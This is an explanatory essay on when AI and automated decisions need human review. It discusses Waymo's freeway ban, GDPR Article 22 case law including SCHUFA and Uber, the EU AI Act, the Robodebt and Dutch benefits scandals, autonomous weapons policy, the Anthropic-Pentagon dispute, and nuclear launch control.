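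Waymo had permission to drive on every kind of road a taxi might need, including freeways, according to its filing with the state (Waymo, 2026). It opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025 but paused them in May 2026, after several cars drove into stretches closed for construction. A federal recall report in June described more than a dozen such cases, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo began reopening freeway routes at the end of July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

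On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too.

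Waymo replied that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that the episodes were largely isolated. But they are hard to call isolated when three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, especially after a recall for the same problem. Waymo's record on surface streets is no defence either, because the benchmark leaves out freeways and the injury count leaves out cars that enter a work zone without hitting anyone.

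The DMV acted six days after the first of these incidents, without waiting for an injury. It could act quickly partly because the restriction was narrow. Waymo's taxis still carry passengers on city streets. Suspending the whole service would have put many people back into cars with human drivers, who crash more often.

Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to California's freeways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Meanwhile, it is testing there with trained specialists on board. That brings back the arrangement that failed in Tempe, so Waymo needs to check that its specialists are watching the road.

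### What made the audit possible

Driving is unusually easy to audit. A crash leaves damage and often a police report, whether or not the operator thinks its car drove well. Governments had counted human crashes and miles for decades, so Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers. Waymo could also start in a few cities with little snow, and the evidence applies to those conditions even if the cars would fail elsewhere.

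Many office and government decisions have none of these advantages. If an agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, its records look the same as for a correct refusal unless the person appeals. The agency may not know how often its own staff make this mistake, in which case it has no human error rate to compare with an AI's. NHTSA could estimate unreported crashes from insurance data and a telephone survey, but people can't report a wrongful refusal if they don't know it was wrong. The harm may also take months to appear, and by then the agency may be using a different version of the AI.

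An agency could build some of what driving already had. It could begin with one simple type of claim, as Waymo began with a few cities, and have independent officers decide a random sample of past claims again without seeing the original decisions. If staff and the AI each erred in 5 percent of claims, showing that the AI was no more than one percentage point worse would take about 5,900 claims decided by each, by the formula used for the clinic. At an hour per claim, reviewing them all would take one officer more than six years. A national agency could afford that, but a small town probably couldn't.

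## Legal and moral requirements for a human decision-maker

An agency that completed such an audit might find that its AI wrongly refuses fewer claims than its staff do. Some people would still object to letting the AI decide, because they think certain decisions, such as stopping a family's income or sending someone to prison, need a human decision-maker whatever the error rates.

### Why accuracy might not be enough

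One objection to full automation concerns responsibility. If an official stops someone's benefits, the claimant can demand a justification, and a superior can discipline the official if the justification is bad. An AI has no job or reputation to lose. Its maker may have to pay a fine, but nobody at the company considered the claimant's case.

Claimants are also owed reasons. A program can correctly print "income above the limit", but someone still has to judge whether that is a good enough reason to refuse this particular person, and be willing to defend that judgment. The claimant may know something that the people who wrote the rule never considered, such as that the income was a single payment to cover a funeral. A right to be heard lets the claimant explain this to someone who can act on it.

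In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. An AI could never become a defendant, as a juror could, so their argument would apply even to a flawless machine.

The opposing case starts with the harm done by a less accurate decision-maker. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 valid claims a year. If its staff wrongly refuse 5 percent and an AI would wrongly refuse 3 percent, keeping the staff means 2,000 more people a year go without money they are owed, and those people might reasonably prefer the AI.

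*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated a similar harm from human bail decisions in New York City. In its simulation, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could have reduced pretrial crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. These figures rest on inference, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Even a much smaller gain would mean that human judgement keeps many people in jail unnecessarily.

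The agency could meet much of the first side's case by letting the AI decide claims, making a named official answerable for the results, and offering a prompt hearing to anyone refused. The hearings would help only people who appeal, so if 40 percent of the 3,000 people wrongly refused did so, the other 1,800 would get no help. The harm must also be reparable. A later hearing can restore a benefit, but it can't help someone who was deported to a country and killed there. The moral case for having a person decide beforehand is therefore strongest when the decision is irreversible, although a less accurate decider also does the most harm in those cases.

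### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law adopts part of each position. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

There are three exceptions. An organisation can automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

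None of the exceptions depends on accuracy, so even an AI that errs once in a million decisions must fall under one. A European version of the clinic could probably stop reviewing renewals for patients who had explicitly agreed, and an audit could help justify doing so. But the clinic would still need a person to reconsider the case of a patient who objected to a refusal, whatever the audit found.

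### When a score makes the decision

Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having a person sign off on the machine's answer. In the leading judgment on this problem, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives to lenders.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had not made the decision, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

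The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court saw a risk that companies would otherwise get around Article 22 of the GDPR, and noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

This test depends on how much the person's judgement affects the outcome, which is more demanding than checking that a person took part. But the court set no figure for "strongly". As with other reviewers, how often loan officers agree with the score doesn't show whether they check it, though planting wrong scores among the real ones would.

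### The Uber cases

Dutch courts have examined human reviewers more directly, in a case where Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious activity and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision, following protocols that required them to consider other facts. In the first ruling, the Amsterdam district court accepted that the team was involved (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

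The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this for three of the drivers in April 2023. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, it found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how the team influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

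The interview gave the driver a chance to be heard, but the court did not ask whether it made the decision more accurate. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), European guidelines require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer could meet that standard and still catch few errors.

The ruling also gave companies a reason to add a human reviewer. The court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions, so drivers could not claim that right if a person had genuinely reviewed their case. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes, and notes that Austria's regulator had taken a broader view. The EU's AI Act has since added a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make with high-risk AI.

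In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over another group of decisions, made between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and there was no final judgment as of October. Uber says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation (Hennis, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, 2026).

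A pending claim would extend Article 22 to decisions that nobody could review one at a time. The Dutch foundation WIE International argues in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its court summons, that Uber breaks the law by automatically setting drivers' pay and choosing who gets each ride. A person can interview a driver before closing an account, but not before every ride. Economists working for the foundation estimate that 48 percent of the Dutch drivers in their data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these figures. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to qualify for one of the article's exceptions or change how it sets pay and assigns rides.

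### Newer rules in the EU and Britain

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the Commission's proposal would replace the article's current prohibition, which has limited exceptions. The Commission also wants to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. An early draft from the Council, which represents member states, kept Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing article applies until they agree.

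Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight must suit the risk and context, so Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. For most uses of remote biometric identification, however, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

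A strong audit could therefore help a company move from approving decisions to monitoring them, but not remove the overseer entirely. That overseer may not be effective. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that a law can guarantee the chance to intervene, but not that the person can still tell when to do so. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, people free to overrule a biased AI did not reliably correct its bias.

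Article 14 was due to apply to many systems from August 2026. In June, the Council approved an amendment that postponed this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Britain went further towards allowing automation when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions, provided they inform people, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, which would include the clinic's. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for companies to avoid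 the rules by having someone approve decisions without examining them.

| Rule | Could an audit help justify ending review of each decision? | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if an exception applies, whatever the accuracy | Reconsider contested decisions made under the contract or consent exception |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for most high-risk systems | Oversee the system and be able to stop it |
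| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, for most decisions without sensitive data | Reconsider contested decisions |

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Two welfare scandals show that both automation and officials' decisions can harm people. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year.

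Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging the income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears not to have reported A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The government would demand repayment of money the student had been entitled to.

The software calculated these averages correctly. It would have passed an audit that compared its output with its instructions, but an audit that checked its output against payslips would have quickly exposed the problem. Automation made the harm much larger because it sent demands far faster than staff could have investigated them. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

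People chose Robodebt's averaging method and kept using it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. Tribunal members later overturned individual debts, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. In 2023 a Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Junior staff added to the harm by approving notices without checking them, but even careful checks of the arithmetic would not have made the debts lawful.

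People caused even more of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority used a risk model to choose applications for closer inspection. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and the officials who reviewed high-risk cases were not told why it had flagged them. That made it hard for them to notice discrimination or correct a mistake.

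The model doesn't explain the harsh treatment that followed. Officials applied an all-or-nothing rule under which parents who had failed to pay a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. In one investigation, officials stopped payments to about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

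A more accurate model would have spared some families from investigation, but those with small mistakes in their paperwork would still have faced ruin. They needed an official or judge willing to consider whether the penalty was fair. These scandals support the moral case for a hearing but also show that human decision-makers with full authority might not grant one.

### Who has to prove that oversight works

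In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by helping to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues). An agency can adopt an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend by promising that an official will make the final decision, then blame the official if the algorithm does harm.

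Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Robodebt should have failed the suitability test, because averaging income could not establish what someone had earned in a given fortnight.

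This proposal would not stop an agency that hides unfavourable legal advice, as Australian officials did. It could also delay a good algorithm while a worse human process continues without anyone having to justify it. An agency could reduce that problem by measuring its staff's errors at the same time. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency that can't show its reviewers catch errors has no basis for telling the public that they make the system safe.

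In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, can take the blame when it fails, even though that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The crash in Tempe is a possible example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had not been watching the road, so at least some of the blame was warranted. But no one at the company faced charges for removing the car's other safeguards.

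Elish's argument weakens the claim that keeping a human in the loop ensures someone can be held responsible. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a harm only if they had the time, information and power to prevent it. If the organisation withheld these, the people who designed the process are responsible, and they would be just as responsible if it had no reviewer.

### Autonomous weapons

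The moral objections to automation are strongest for decisions to kill. Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that letting a machine decide whom to kill treats the victim as less than a person, even if the target is lawful. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it might be unfair to hold anyone responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime.

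The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion, and that robots might eventually follow the laws of war more reliably. If so, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Tests could in principle settle whether Arkin is right about error rates, but they couldn't resolve Heyns's objection.

American policy doesn't prohibit weapons that select targets by themselves. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to release the weapon.

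U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy that adapts. Test results can therefore help justify removing the person who approves individual strikes, but not the commander who decides to use the weapon.

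Speed is a strong reason to let defensive weapons fire without a person approving each shot. A missile that travels 700 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away will arrive in about 36 seconds. If ten arrive together, a crew that approved each shot would have less than four seconds per missile. A navy whose opponent automates its attacks will be under pressure to automate its defences. Human supervision may add little at that speed. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, although both batteries had human crews.

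An autonomous weapon is much harder to audit than a driverless taxi. To show that it mistakes a civilian for a fighter less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers would need about 3,000 correct decisions in a row in realistic conditions. Wars provide few comparable cases, and an enemy who learns how the weapon recognises fighters will change clothes, vehicles or tactics, making earlier test results out of date. Investigators may be unable to establish who the dead were, and the army that fired often controls the evidence. People may also disagree about whether an attack's military value justified the expected civilian deaths.

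Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026, and an expert group has worked on a draft text that would require human judgement and control suited to the context. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Both Russia and the United States have opposed a binding treaty. In 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly to hold further consultations, which could offer a way around the consensus rule.

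### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. Better test results could in principle overcome that objection, but not one like Heyns's.

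On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and published a clause from it that bars the use of its AI to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause alone may rule out little, since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

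Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case. The lawsuits concern the government's power to punish a supplier, so neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

### Nuclear launch

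Nuclear powers have made firmer statements about their own nuclear arsenals. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. These are political commitments, and other countries have no reliable way to verify them.

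No audit could justify removing the human from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. No warning system has ever been tested on a large nuclear attack, because none has happened, and acting on a single false alarm could kill millions of people. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five approaching American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. One case can't show how often officers would judge correctly, but the system could not have corrected its own mistake in time.

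Requiring a human to make the final decision does not settle how much AI may shape the information behind it. A president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack. If an AI had combined the satellite and radar data into a single warning and left out a sign that the warning was false, the president would have to decide without that information, like the physician whose summary omits spironolactone.
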